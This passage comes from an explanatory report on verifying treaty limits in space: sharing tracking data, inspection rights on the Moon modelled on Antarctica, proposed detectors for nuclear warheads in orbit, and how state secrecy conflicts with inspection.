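The Dutch study compares three networks that share some of their data. The European Union's network sends collision warnings to registered users but does not publish its full catalogue. The US-led Joint Commercial Operations buys data from a commercial network of 150 sites and gives the results only to military operators. The American civil system, TraCSS, has the most open policy and plans a public catalogue. But in August 2026 it was still in pilot mode because of uncertainty over its budget, although more than 70 satellite owners had joined (Jewett, 2026,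 *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*).

Governments withhold observations of their own military satellites. They also withhold measurements made at the limit of a sensor's ability, because these would reveal how well it performs. Public catalogues are therefore likely to have gaps where a verifier would most want to look. Tracking networks usually withhold error margins and sensor details too. The Netherlands Space Office argues that without these, nobody outside the network can verify a claim about where an object was.

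A state without its own sensors can buy data from companies. LeoLabs (2026), an American company, says its catalogue holds more than 26,000 objects, and ExoAnalytic Solutions uses over 250 telescopes to watch geostationary orbit. Silverstein thinks such companies could offer a less political view than a rival government would. The companies could also stay silent to protect contracts with their largest customers, or publish a finding that forces a government to react to a violation it would have preferred to ignore.

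The tracking company LeoLabs shows how hard neutrality would be to achieve. In June 2026 it announced a new radar for the United States and its allies, and advertised its tracking of Chinese military reconnaissance satellites. Its measurements may be excellent, but Beijing would have little reason to accept the company as a neutral judge. Governments would probably find an accusation more convincing if rivals' sensors had recorded the same event.

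There are several proposals for sharing tracking data. Silverstein describes a clearing house that would receive data from all parties, and a narrower arrangement that would let a state demand data about one suspicious event. The narrower version exposes less but takes longer, and it favours states that already have good sensors. He doubts that governments will pay for a shared global network, since they would rather fund their own. The Dutch study suggests an independent organisation with access to the existing databases. The Asia-Pacific Space Cooperation Organization, led by China, already has a modest form of sharing that combines telescopes in several member countries, including Peru.

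### Visits to the Moon and other worlds

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty requires stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to be open to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult and avoid endangering people or disrupting work.

In 2023 Silverstein found no case of a state using this right, partly because there was so little to inspect. It is therefore unsettled whether the right is meant for checking the ban on military bases and weapons tests or mainly for keeping astronauts safe. The condition of reciprocity is also unclear. A government might argue that a country with no base of its own has no right to visit because it has nothing to offer in return.

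American negotiators modelled the article on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which has a longer record. Its Article VII lets the countries that take part in decisions send inspectors anywhere on the continent at any time, including to each other's stations, without having to give notice. New Zealand made the first inspection, of two American stations, in 1963. There had been 60 by February 2020, according to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, whose author led an American inspection that year. His team gave the first station about 36 hours' notice, went into every part of the three stations it visited, and found no weapons and no violations of the rule on peaceful use.

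Inspections continue despite worse relations between the major powers. In January 2026 the United States inspected sites that included Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that the treaty's members welcomed the inspection report.

Antarctic inspection coverage is thin, however. The French station Dumont d'Urville went uninspected from 1995 until Australian observers visited in December 2023, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, write that some facilities have never been inspected, mainly because of cost, logistics and weather. They also note that hosts usually get prior notice, for the inspectors' safety. Countries tend to inspect the areas they know.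 All six of Argentina's inspections and all six of Chile's were in areas those countries claim.

Declarations have worked less well than visits. Only 10 of the 29 countries with decision rights filed their annual report every year in the ten years to 2023, and China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Some academics also doubt that Antarctic inspectors can recognise equipment with both civilian and military uses. For example, inspectors may not be able to tell whose signals an antenna receives, even up close.

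All of these difficulties would be worse for a lunar inspection. The journey takes about three days, and other countries would see the launch, so the host would have at least that long to prepare even if the visitors gave no notice. A crew could not hide a building or a reactor in that time, but it could easily destroy a culture or delete a program. A state without its own lander would have to travel with another country, perhaps an ally of the one it suspected. Landing nearby is also dangerous because the engine exhaust throws dust and rock at the base. The host therefore has a valid reason to keep visitors at a distance, but it could also use that reason as an excuse.

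Mai and Mathe report a similar worry about "safety zones" around lunar equipment. One speaker feared that states could use the zones to exclude others, while another argued that the zones should only mark where liability changes, not keep anyone out. Few places on the Moon have enough sunlight and safe ground, so bases will probably cluster. This may make inspection easier, since a neighbour could send an inspector by rover. Such inspections would favour countries already there, as in Antarctica.

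Robots would remove the danger to inspectors, though Article XII does not settle whether a machine counts as a representative. Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth sees the result of a command after about 2.6 seconds. The delay is inconvenient but manageable, as Soviet teams showed by driving rovers on the Moon this way in the 1970s.

Signals take between about three and 22 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars. Asking the host a question and getting a reply could take 45 minutes, and a robot would have to choose where to look next without instructions from Earth. The journey is a bigger problem, because efficient launch opportunities come about every 26 months and the flight takes roughly seven months. If a suspicion arose just after one opportunity had passed, an inspector might not arrive for nearly three years. For an inspection to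 meet Nitze's standard, the inspector or robot has to be on Mars before anyone suspects a violation.

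## Payload inspection: finding out what a satellite carries

An inspector can learn what is inside a satellite only if something from the payload reaches an instrument outside. Nuclear warheads are the best-studied case because they give off radiation and can be made to give off more by irradiating them. A payload signature is a trace that an outside instrument can detect and that ordinary payloads do not produce.

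Inspectors could check a satellite for a warhead's signature on the ground before launch. In orbit, they could use passive inspection, which measures what a satellite naturally gives off, or active inspection, which sends a beam into the satellite and measures what comes back. The two most detailed proposals for inspection in orbit, one passive and one active, rest on computer simulations, and nobody has flown either instrument.

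### Before launch

Uranium and plutonium emit neutrons and gamma rays, but weakly. At 10 to 20 metres from a warhead the radiation barely stands out from the natural background, according to Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026). Specialised instruments do better, and in July 1989 Soviet and American physicists tested some on a missile warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea. The Americans put a gamma-ray detector three metres from the lid of the launch tube and could tell, among other things, that some of the uranium inside had been in a reactor. A Soviet team circling the ship in a helicopter detected the warhead's neutrons from 76 metres.

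Inspectors at a launch site could measure from similar distances, with plenty of time. At 4 kilometres, the neutrons that reached the helicopter would be spread about 2,800 times more thinly, and natural radiation is also much stronger in orbit. Porteous recounts that in 1962 a committee advising President Kennedy thought that some inspection before launch might be feasible but that the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. Military planners later considered putting nuclear detectors on Program 922, an interceptor meant to approach satellites closely, but the government cut its funding before any test flight.

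The specialists who met in Geneva in May 2026 discussed routine launch-site inspections and challenge inspections, according to GCSP. Neither would help with the 16,946 payloads already in orbit by Huber's count. After examining a satellite, inspectors would also have to seal it or keep it in sight until launch, so that the owner could not swap it for another.

Inspecting an object up close does not guarantee success either. In 2002, ABC News journalists shipped about seven kilograms of depleted uranium into the Port of New York. When shielded, depleted uranium looks much like bomb material to a detector. Customs officers had marked the container as high-risk and screened it, but their equipment missed the uranium.

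### Passive inspection with cosmic protons

Radiation in orbit would probably mask a warhead's own radioactivity. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) instead looks for a stronger signal that the space environment produces. *Nature* published the study, by Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) physicist Areg Danagoulian, in July 2026.

He imagines a thermonuclear weapon in the orbit of Kosmos-2553, about 2,000 kilometres up. Cosmic rays from beyond the Solar System strike the atmosphere and release neutrons, some of which fly upwards. A small fraction of these decay into protons and electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps in the inner Van Allen radiation belt. Protons above 200 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of particle energy) are most plentiful roughly 1,800 to 3,700 kilometres above the magnetic equator, a region the satellite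 crosses twice per orbit.

When such a proton hits a heavy nucleus, it knocks out neutrons, a process called spallation. Danagoulian uses a formula from laboratory work in which each proton hitting a thick block of uranium releases about 50 × (E − 0.12) neutrons, where E is the proton's energy in thousands of MeV. A 400 MeV proton therefore releases about 14. The uranium is in the weapon's radiation case, a heavy shell that helps set off the second stage of the explosion. He assumes a target of 50 by 20 centimetres and adds up the protons that would hit it along the orbit, which gives about 9.1 × 10^10 neutrons in six hours, or some four million a second on average.

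The inspector's detector has two panels, each 30 by 30 centimetres, set 10 centimetres apart. They would fit in a 9U CubeSat, a satellite made of nine 10-centimetre cubes. Each panel consists of 900 small blocks of a plastic that flashes when a particle hits it, with thin diamond plates above and below. Protons and electrons set off both the diamond and the plastic. Neutrons usually pass through the diamond and set off only the plastic, so the instrument discards every flash that comes with a diamond signal.

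Most of the remaining neutrons come from the atmosphere. The inspector flies beneath the suspect, so that neutrons from the warhead arrive from above and atmospheric ones from below. When a neutron bounces in the first panel and then hits the second, the instrument calculates the angle through which it turned from the energy it lost in the first panel and its flight time to the second. If the neutron came from straight above, this should match the angle between the vertical and the line joining the two hits. The instrument keeps the neutron only if the two angles differ by less than about 18 degrees. In simulation, 87 per cent of the warhead neutrons that registered in both panels passed this test.

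Few neutrons register in both panels, however. Danagoulian calculates that the instrument would record only 0.54 per cent of the warhead neutrons that reach it. Charged particles also interrupt detection, because each time one hits the diamond, the instrument discards signals from a block of 13 by 13 pixels for 1.5 billionths of a second. These hits are so frequent that each pixel works only 77 per cent of the time.

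The expected number of recorded neutrons is then

c = (Y/6) × t × A/(4πd²) × ε × p,

where Y is the 9.1 × 10^10 neutrons released in six hours, t the observation time in hours, A the panel's area (0.09 square metres), d the distance in metres, ε the 0.54 per cent efficiency and p the 77 per cent working time.

In 7.2 days the warhead releases about 2.6 × 10^12 neutrons. At 4 kilometres they have spread over a sphere of about 200 million square metres, and about 1,170 of them pass through the panel. Detection efficiency reduces the expected count to 6.3, and the blind periods reduce it further to 4.9. Neutrons arrive at random, so the chance of recording none is e^−4.9, or about 0.8 per cent, and the chance of recording at least one is just over 99 per cent.

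False counts matter because a single neutron would trigger the alarm. Danagoulian simulated 1.68 billion atmospheric neutrons, and none passed the direction test. About 18 million would hit the detector in 7.2 days, so if no more than one in 1.68 billion gets through, the chance of a false alarm in that time is below 1.1 per cent. This limit is slightly optimistic, because a simulation with no failures is also compatible with a somewhat higher rate. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the limit would be about 3 per cent.

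An agency could reduce false alarms by requiring a second neutron. Based on the published figures, it would still detect the warhead a little over 95 per cent of the time, and atmospheric neutrons would cause a false alarm in fewer than one in 10,000 inspections.

With ten detectors, Danagoulian says, the time falls to about 15 hours. Bringing all ten to within 1 kilometre makes the signal 16 times stronger and cuts the time to about an hour, short enough for a single fly-by. Meduza gives the one-hour figure for a single detector, but one detector would need about 11 hours at that distance.

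### What the calculation leaves open

The equation assumes a constant distance of 4 kilometres. In the orbit Danagoulian describes, the inspector loops around the suspect and passes beneath it once per revolution, but the suspect crosses the dense part of the belt twice. He suggests that a second inspector could double the opportunities. A single inspector that could use only half of the crossings would probably need about two weeks.

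His main result also assumes that the weapon has no shielding. Polyethylene, a hydrogen-rich plastic, slows neutrons until the detector no longer registers them. He estimates that 10 centimetres of it lets through 12 per cent of the signal, and 20 centimetres only 3.4 per cent. The inspector would need a panel of about 1.6 by 1.7 metres to finish in a week against the thicker shield. The plastic would also insulate the warhead, which gives off about 10 watts of heat. That heat could build up over years in orbit and make the weapon less reliable.

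Lead and tungsten also release neutrons under proton bombardment. Danagoulian argues that conventional satellites consist mainly of aluminium and hydrogen-rich materials, which release very few, so a strong signal would still point to a weapon. But a government that wanted to embarrass the inspectors could put lead ballast in a harmless satellite to provoke a false accusation. Reactors and radioactive power sources could also be mistaken for a warhead. Several of the Geneva specialists said that existing and emerging instruments could tell the difference, given high enough resolution and a short enough distance. Porteous proposes that states announce such payloads in advance.

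The method relies on protons in the radiation belt. Most Starlink satellites fly at a few hundred kilometres, far below where those protons are most plentiful, so a warhead hidden in one would give a much weaker signal. The belt's radiation also strains the inspector's electronics, and the version published in *Nature* does not settle whether anyone can build a detector that works reliably there. Danagoulian told Physics World that this is "to be determined" (*Satellite-based sensor system designed to detect nuclear weapons in space*). The weapon's exact composition, which is classified, could strengthen or weaken the signal, though his assumed 95 kilograms of uranium is probably low for a real warhead.

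Murphy and Jovanovic, in *Proton-Induced Nuclear Material Signatures for Space-Based Verification*, simulate how space protons, and the neutrons they release from a spacecraft's own structure, could split nuclei in a few kilograms of hidden bomb material. They say that realistic shapes and shielding still need study. The University of Florida (2026) has a project to build detectors for monitoring nuclear materials in orbit.

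### Active inspection

An inspector that carries its own beam does not need the radiation belt, but the beam can be mistaken for an attack. In the 1980s, American missile-defence researchers studied using particle beams to tell warheads from decoys at 1,000 kilometres within tens of milliseconds. Huber notes that the satellites would have been immense and that the same beam could have disabled its target within seconds.

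The closest thing to working hardware is an X-ray system from ThinkOrbital, a company in Colorado. It uses two satellites on opposite sides of the target, one carrying the X-ray source and the other the receiver. According to Aerospace America, the company planned to launch the receiver in July 2026 and the source in January 2027, then scan a target chosen by the US Space Force from 1 kilometre away, with a later test at 10 kilometres. The image should show the different materials on board, which would reveal much more than whether there is a warhead. All three spacecraft have to stay in line during the scan, so the Geneva specialists thought X-rays best suited to a target whose owner cooperates.

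Huber, a physicist at Virginia Tech, proposes a narrower test. In his design, a laser pulse accelerates electrons to nearly 1,000 MeV inside a device about 10 centimetres long. A second laser pulse hits the electrons head-on, and some of its light rebounds as photons of up to about 16 MeV. Photons near that energy are effective at splitting uranium and plutonium nuclei, which then release neutrons.

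The beam's radius grows by only about half a metre per kilometre, and the beam just fills the body of a Starlink satellite at 4.39 kilometres. Up to that distance nearly the whole beam hits the target, so only the returning neutrons thin out with distance, and doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter. With an ordinary, wide beam the outgoing radiation would thin out too, and doubling the distance would cut the signal to a sixteenth.

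Aluminium, copper and other materials in a harmless satellite also release neutrons when the beam hits them, and the fast ones look much like a warhead's. The slow neutrons differ, because the high explosive around a warhead's core slows many neutrons on their way out, while an ordinary satellite emits almost no slow ones. The detector can switch off during the reflected flash of the beam and miss very little, because at 1 kilometre the flash returns after about 7 millionths of a second and a typical fast fission neutron arrives after about 51.

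Huber tested the design on an object harder to tell from a warhead, a 60-kilogram ball of depleted uranium. Its neutron signal was close to the warhead's, but its gamma rays almost stopped after ten millionths of a second. The warhead emitted gamma rays for about a thousandth of a second because each fission set off others. A second, closer inspection would look for this longer emission. This test addresses the problem of heavy ballast more directly than Danagoulian's method does.

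He simulates three kinds of inspector. The range in the table is the greatest distance at which an inspector detects a warhead in a single encounter 90 per cent of the time, with one false alarm per thousand harmless satellites.

| Inspector | How it meets the target | Beam pulses per second | Detector area | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | Joins the target's orbit and fires for up to about six minutes | 1,000 | 1 m² | 1.76 km |
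| Steered fly-by | Adjusts its course to pass close, then fires for under a second | 10,000 | 10 m² | 0.71 km |
| Drifting fly-by | Waits for natural crossings, with almost no propulsion | 100,000 | 10 m² | 2.91 km |

An inspected satellite receives at most 0.25 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) from the beam, compared with the 20 to 100 gray it would absorb from its surroundings in five years. Huber concludes that the beam could not damage a satellite even at close range.

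He acknowledges that laboratories have produced electron beams with roughly the energy and charge he needs, but not in this combination, and that no laser of this power has qualified for spaceflight at thousands of pulses a second. A drifting fly-by craft would draw 1,600 kilowatts while firing, but it would fire so rarely that its average consumption would be about 4 watts, and he thinks batteries or capacitors could supply the bursts. A first experiment could be much more modest, since a follower that fired 100 times a second would need less than an hour at full range.

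### The fleet and the awkward orbits

Checking every Starlink satellite on Huber's target list in five years would take 69 followers or a mixed fleet of 20 spacecraft. In the mixed fleet, four drifting fly-by craft at different altitudes would reach 97 per cent of the satellites, and 16 followers would visit the remaining 239. The mixed fleet needs a laser that fires a hundred times as often and a 1,200-kilogram detector, ten times as heavy as a follower's. If the agency inspected only a random tenth of the constellation, one steered fly-by craft could reach 783 of the 785 satellites in the sample, and one follower could visit the other two.

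Half of the 69 followers serve 141 satellites or more, but some serve only one. The number varies because the Earth's bulge at the equator makes the plane of a low orbit turn slowly around the Earth's axis, at a speed that depends on altitude and tilt. A follower can climb or drop slightly, wait without using fuel while the difference in speed brings its plane into line with the target's, and then return to the target's altitude.

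Waiting does not work for sun-synchronous orbits. Operators choose the tilt of these orbits so that the plane turns once a year and keeps the same angle to the Sun, so all such planes turn at the same speed whatever their altitude, and the gap between them never closes. The inspector has to turn its own plane by firing its engine, which takes a velocity change of about 130 metres per second for each degree. Huber gives each follower 5,000 metres per second for the whole mission, enough to turn its plane by less than 40 degrees. One group of 61 low sun-synchronous satellites needs five inspectors. Another group of 400 is easier to inspect because its satellites share twelve planes, and an inspector can stay in one of them.

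He would use another method, such as ground inspection, for 67 of the most awkward satellites, which would reduce the number of inspectors needed by 11. The reduction would take some years, because inspectors on the ground could check only the replacements for satellites already in orbit.

The target list has a larger gap. Huber left out 1,832 Starlink satellites, almost a fifth of the total, that had recently changed altitude or tilt. Huber assumed they were travelling to or from their stations. A state that wanted to hide a warhead in the constellation might keep it in a satellite that never settles at a station, so an agency would need a rule for how long a satellite may stay in transit before inspectors can demand to see it.

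### What the target's owner has to agree to

Huber concludes that the method is impossible without a treaty, and for technical reasons. The parties would have to agree on at least these points:

- how many satellites inspectors may visit each year and how they choose them, with advance notice and a period in which the target must hold its orbit;
- how to set the path of approach according to the real risk of collision;
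- a live procedure for managing each approach, including the conditions for breaking it off;
- the radiation dose and the peak dose rate that a satellite may receive, perhaps set separately for each target;
- when a second inspection takes place and how inspectors carry it out.

He adds that inspectors should also undergo inspection on the ground, so that every party can see that the beam works and is harmless.

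The first provision matters most when the owner is uncooperative. A steered fly-by craft commits to its pass about a day ahead and has to come within 0.71 kilometres of the target. If the target then speeds up by one centimetre per second, it will be about 2.6 kilometres from where the inspector expects it at the time of the pass. A follower could chase it, but on a typical tour the follower has only enough fuel to change its speed by about 35 metres per second for each target, and the target could move again.

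An owner could do this innocently. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, and Huber infers that they typically dodge anything due to pass within roughly 700 metres. That is almost exactly the range of the steered fly-by craft, so without a rule requiring satellites to hold their orbits, the normal safety system would spoil many inspections. A government could always blame the safety system for a failed inspection.

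Danagoulian's detector emits nothing, so it could in principle inspect a satellite without permission. ScienceAlert reports that he hopes for either cooperative inspections or independent monitoring. The Geneva specialists made the same point about a gamma-ray spectrometer, which one satellite could use to inspect another without the owner's help. But the inspecting satellite has to stay within a few kilometres of the suspect for a week, and Meduza points out that the suspect can move away. *A Tiny Spy Satellite Could Find A Hidden Nuke in Orbit* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Angela Di Fulvio, a nuclear scientist at the University of Illinois, doubts that a simple CubeSat has enough propulsion even to hold its position. If a satellite moved away every time an inspector arrived, other governments would infer that its owner was hiding something, but they would not have proof.

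### How close is too close

Danagoulian treats the inspection distance as a political question. He writes that a fly-by is too close if it might set off a crisis, and that there is no hard evidence of how close that is. He therefore looked at approaches that states have already tolerated. The Russian satellite Luch Olymp passed within 4 kilometres of a commercial communications satellite in 2022, and its successor came within 5 kilometres of another in February 2025. According to Russian observations, American surveillance satellites came within 10 kilometres of five Russian satellites between 2016 and 2018. Since none of these approaches led to a serious political crisis, he judged 4 to 10 kilometres acceptable and used 4 in his calculation.

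Huber rejects the idea of a politically acceptable distance, which he writes "has no technical foundation", and says the risk of collision is what matters. With position sensors accurate to 20 metres, two Starlink satellites that passed 200 metres apart would have about a 2 in 10^22 chance of colliding. Objects in orbit already come within a kilometre of one another about once every 44 seconds. He fears that if negotiators settle on a round number of kilometres, no affordable instrument will work at that distance. Porteous, by contrast, wants inspection protocols to include mandatory minimum distances between satellites.

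In October 2026 the Russian military satellite Kosmos-2612 came much closer than 4 kilometres to ICEYE-X36, a radar satellite owned by the American arm of a Finnish company that supplies Ukraine. At first it stayed 2 to 3 kilometres away, according to Fakti.bg's *Russian satellite came dangerously close to ICEYE-X36*. The tracking company LeoLabs then put the gap at about 500 metres, and the imaging company Vantor photographed the two 1.02 kilometres apart. *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft*, published by The Insider, reports that other tracking services gave 26 metres. The estimates differ because trackers have trouble measuring the gap between two objects moving almost together. Nobody reported damage, but the think tank CSIS warned that observers should assume the Russian satellite could threaten the other one.

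The approach drew alarm although the two craft were under control and an accidental collision was unlikely. Danagoulian is therefore right that collision risk is the wrong measure for an uninvited visit. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert, thinks even the distance Danagoulian proposes would cause trouble. In Scientific American's *Detecting hidden nuclear weapons in space may be possible using cosmic rays*, he said that 4 kilometres is very close in space and that a week of shadowing could have political repercussions. Juliana Süß, a security analyst in Berlin, told Andrews that Russia would see the inspector coming and would feel singled out even if a UN body had sent it.

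The same approach is almost routine when the satellite's owner consents. In June 2026 Rocket Lab launched a spacecraft called Puma for the US Space Force. True Anomaly's *First VICTUS HAZE Mission Complete* describes how the company's Jackal satellite circled Puma several times and photographed it within hours of its arrival in orbit. The two companies planned to keep practising for six months and to swap the roles of chaser and target, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The exercise showed that the manoeuvres Huber needs are feasible, though neither craft was looking for a warhead. His argument about collision risk applies to inspections of this kind, which both sides have agreed to.

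### What would count as a signature

Inspectors can look for a nuclear warhead from outside a satellite because the warhead contains kilograms of uranium or plutonium, which ordinary satellites do not carry, and because neutrons pass through the satellite's skin. The owner cannot remove the signature, since the warhead needs the metal to work, and shielding it adds weight and traps heat.

Software leaves no comparable trace. The same chips can run permitted and forbidden programs, and copying a program onto a satellite adds no mass. An observer could estimate how much electrical power a satellite has for computing from the size of its solar panels, but could not tell what it computes.

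An engineered bacterium consists of the same elements as a natural one, so a beam that splits nuclei would get the same response from both. They differ in the order of the letters in their DNA, which someone has to read from a sample. Particles engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre raise a similar problem, because Huber's photons react with atomic nuclei regardless of how the atoms are arranged. A block of titanium dioxide would give the same response as an equal mass of titanium dioxide nanoparticles.

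For these technologies, the evidence would have to come from inside the satellite, as a record of what its chips have run, a DNA sequence or a microscope image. Huber's inspectors need the owner to keep the satellite in its orbit throughout the approach, which can take many days, and the measurements. An inspector of software or cells would need the owner to hand over the contents or, before launch, to install a measuring device that both sides trust.

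## State secrecy: when inspection reveals too much

A government that opens a satellite to inspectors cannot easily choose what they notice. Suppose inspectors looking for a warhead found a telescope with a 2.4-metre mirror on a reconnaissance satellite. From 250 kilometres up, that mirror could at best pick out details about seven centimetres across. The inspectors' own military would then know roughly what the satellite can photograph and what to hide from it. Fear of such exposure is one of the main reasons the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit included no inspections.

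### The decision of 1962 and 1963

President Eisenhower proposed a ban in 1960 and insisted on "appropriate verification" through the United Nations, as Porteous recounts. By 1962 the United States had a young spy-satellite programme to protect. On 26 May, President Kennedy told the State Department to set up a committee on the problem in a memorandum titled *Negotiations on Disarmament and Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*. He wanted to keep working for disarmament without "compromising highly classified programs" (*National Security Action Memorandums*).

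The Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy included the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites and whose existence the government kept secret until 1992. Defence officials feared that foreign inspectors near American spacecraft would learn what the satellites could do. The committee also thought that existing instruments could miss a small warhead, and Porteous reports that it unanimously opposed any ban. Secretary of State Dean Rusk forwarded its *Report on Political and Informational Aspects of Satellite Reconnaissance Policy* on 2 July, but told Kennedy that members still disagreed on two of the recommendations.

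Later in July, according to Porteous, Kennedy asked in a memo whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case, and what its own systems could detect without Soviet help. That autumn he approved recommendations on a separate arms control measure for space but wanted to be told before anyone took a proposal to the United Nations, as his aide Carl Kaysen told the secretary of state and others.

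Soviet officials had the same worry. In September 1963 the diplomat Igor Usachev privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection. Garthoff replied that Washington would not insist on it, and the Soviet foreign minister soon publicly proposed a joint declaration. According to The Space Review, Moscow agreed only on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch. The UN General Assembly adopted the ban as a resolution in October, and its wording later went into Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty.

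Accounts differ on how much the Americans thought they could detect. Porteous stresses that they could not detect a warhead in orbit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, cite a CIA paper that called the American ability to tell harmless Soviet satellites from weapon platforms "substantial", and a 1966 report that concluded a programme of bombs in orbit would be extremely difficult to conceal. Both accounts can be true, because a programme involves factories, tests and repeated launches that a single warhead need not. Kennedy's officials also left room to change course. One adviser remarked that 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be a reason to worry, and there are now more than 15,000.

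### Why assurance and secrecy conflict

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a general theory on this conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin with a puzzle. Rivals who fear secret cheating could simply let each other look, so fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why they seldom agree to limits. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Both sides would gain from a limit, because it saves them the cost of an arms race or a war.
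2. A state will keep to the limit only if its rival is likely enough to catch it cheating. This sets a minimum level of monitoring.
3. If spies and satellites already provide that level, the two sides can agree without inspection.
4. If they do not, the state has to let its rival in. But access also exposes weaknesses that have nothing to do with the limit, and the rival could exploit them. This sets a maximum level of monitoring.
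5. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no amount of access both reassures one side and protects the other, and there is no agreement.

The minimum comes from an inequality. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, it is approximately

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a round that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the agreement, G is what the cheater gains from the new weapon compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, since the agreement ends when either the weapon appears or the rival discovers the attempt. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

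With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the temptation is 5 and τ must be at least 44 per cent. If the state could arm a little faster, with λ = 0.13, the minimum would rise to 63 per cent. Suppose inspections could reach 44 per cent without showing the rival where to strike, but not 63 per cent. The faster state would then get no agreement, although both sides would still want one.

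Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to break it. Their explanation therefore depends on what else inspectors learn.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors. The sites it guarded most closely were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing this danger. Senior Americans took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons.

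Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could follow the work. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors in factories. Britain resisted such inspections because the inspectors would have seen how little war material it held, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The French might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend them.

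The conflict between secrecy and inspection eased during the INF talks of the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile facility at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own. It later proposed continuous access to only one production plant. Soviet leaders concluded that their military's objections were meant more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet strength.

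The historical evidence about motives is good, but the theory is hard to refute because Coe and Vaynman judge how severe a conflict was by what officials believed at the time. When Soviet leaders changed their minds, the conflict counted as mild by definition. Domestic politics, Gallagher's rival explanation, could account for some of that change. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. Her 2026 book argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

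The space ban fits the theory fairly well. Both governments refused access because they feared spying, and they agreed to a ban that relied on their own sensors. But those sensors could not find a hidden warhead, so Coe and Vaynman would have to argue that the temptation to cheat was low. It probably was, since missiles on the ground could already deliver the same bombs. A weapon meant to destroy satellites, which US officials accuse Russia of developing, might be more tempting to keep in orbit.

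### Which technologies can bear inspection

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, a defence scholar, use two variables to explain why the conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and therefore how much else an inspector would see. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and that access is more dangerous when integration is high.

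They applied the two variables to 24 weapon technologies. The table shows some of their cases, with data centres added.

| Technology | Military use easy to tell apart? | Widely used? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos since about 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, at first without inspection |
| Warships between the wars | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspection |
| Plants that make nuclear fuel | No | No | International inspection |
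| Satellites before 1970 | Yes | No | Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, without inspection |
| Satellites since 1970 | No | Yes | No new limits on weapons |
| Biological laboratories since 1953 | No | Yes, in industry | Weapons ban without routine inspection |
| Data centres | The building yes, its use no | Increasingly | No limits |

Nuclear plants show that inspectors can cope with an ambiguous technology if it is separate from everything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no wider military danger. They also saw that inspection would convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

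By the 1980s armies, shipping companies and surveyors all relied on satellites, and the dispute over the Space Shuttle had shown how hard it was to tell a repair craft from a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections to check a ban on anti-satellite weapons could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing too much.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the same "dead zone", where the need for access and the danger of access are both high. Daley is slightly more hopeful about the hardware, placing large training clusters between silos and biology. The clusters need thousands of chips, cooling and a great deal of power, so they are hard to hide. However, one cluster may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons laboratory. A data centre in orbit would have this problem as well as the satellite's.

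The classification has some weak points. Only two cases, silo-era rockets and early satellites, fall in the most favourable group. The Biological Weapons Convention is an agreement in the dead zone, yet Vaynman and Volpe count it as support because nobody can verify it properly. Vaynman's two papers explain the missile limits of the 1970s differently. With Coe she credits better reconnaissance satellites, while with Volpe she argues that Soviet military and space rockets had come to look different, so the same cameras could tell them apart. If Volpe and Vaynman are right, a state can help verification by making its permitted objects look different from forbidden ones.

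### Filtering what inspectors learn

An information barrier is a device or procedure that gives inspectors a yes-or-no answer and hides the measurements behind it. In a simple version used under the INF Treaty, a sensor at the exit of a missile plant showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. For a warhead, a detector and a small computer in a sealed box would compare the radiation with an agreed threshold and turn on a green or red light.

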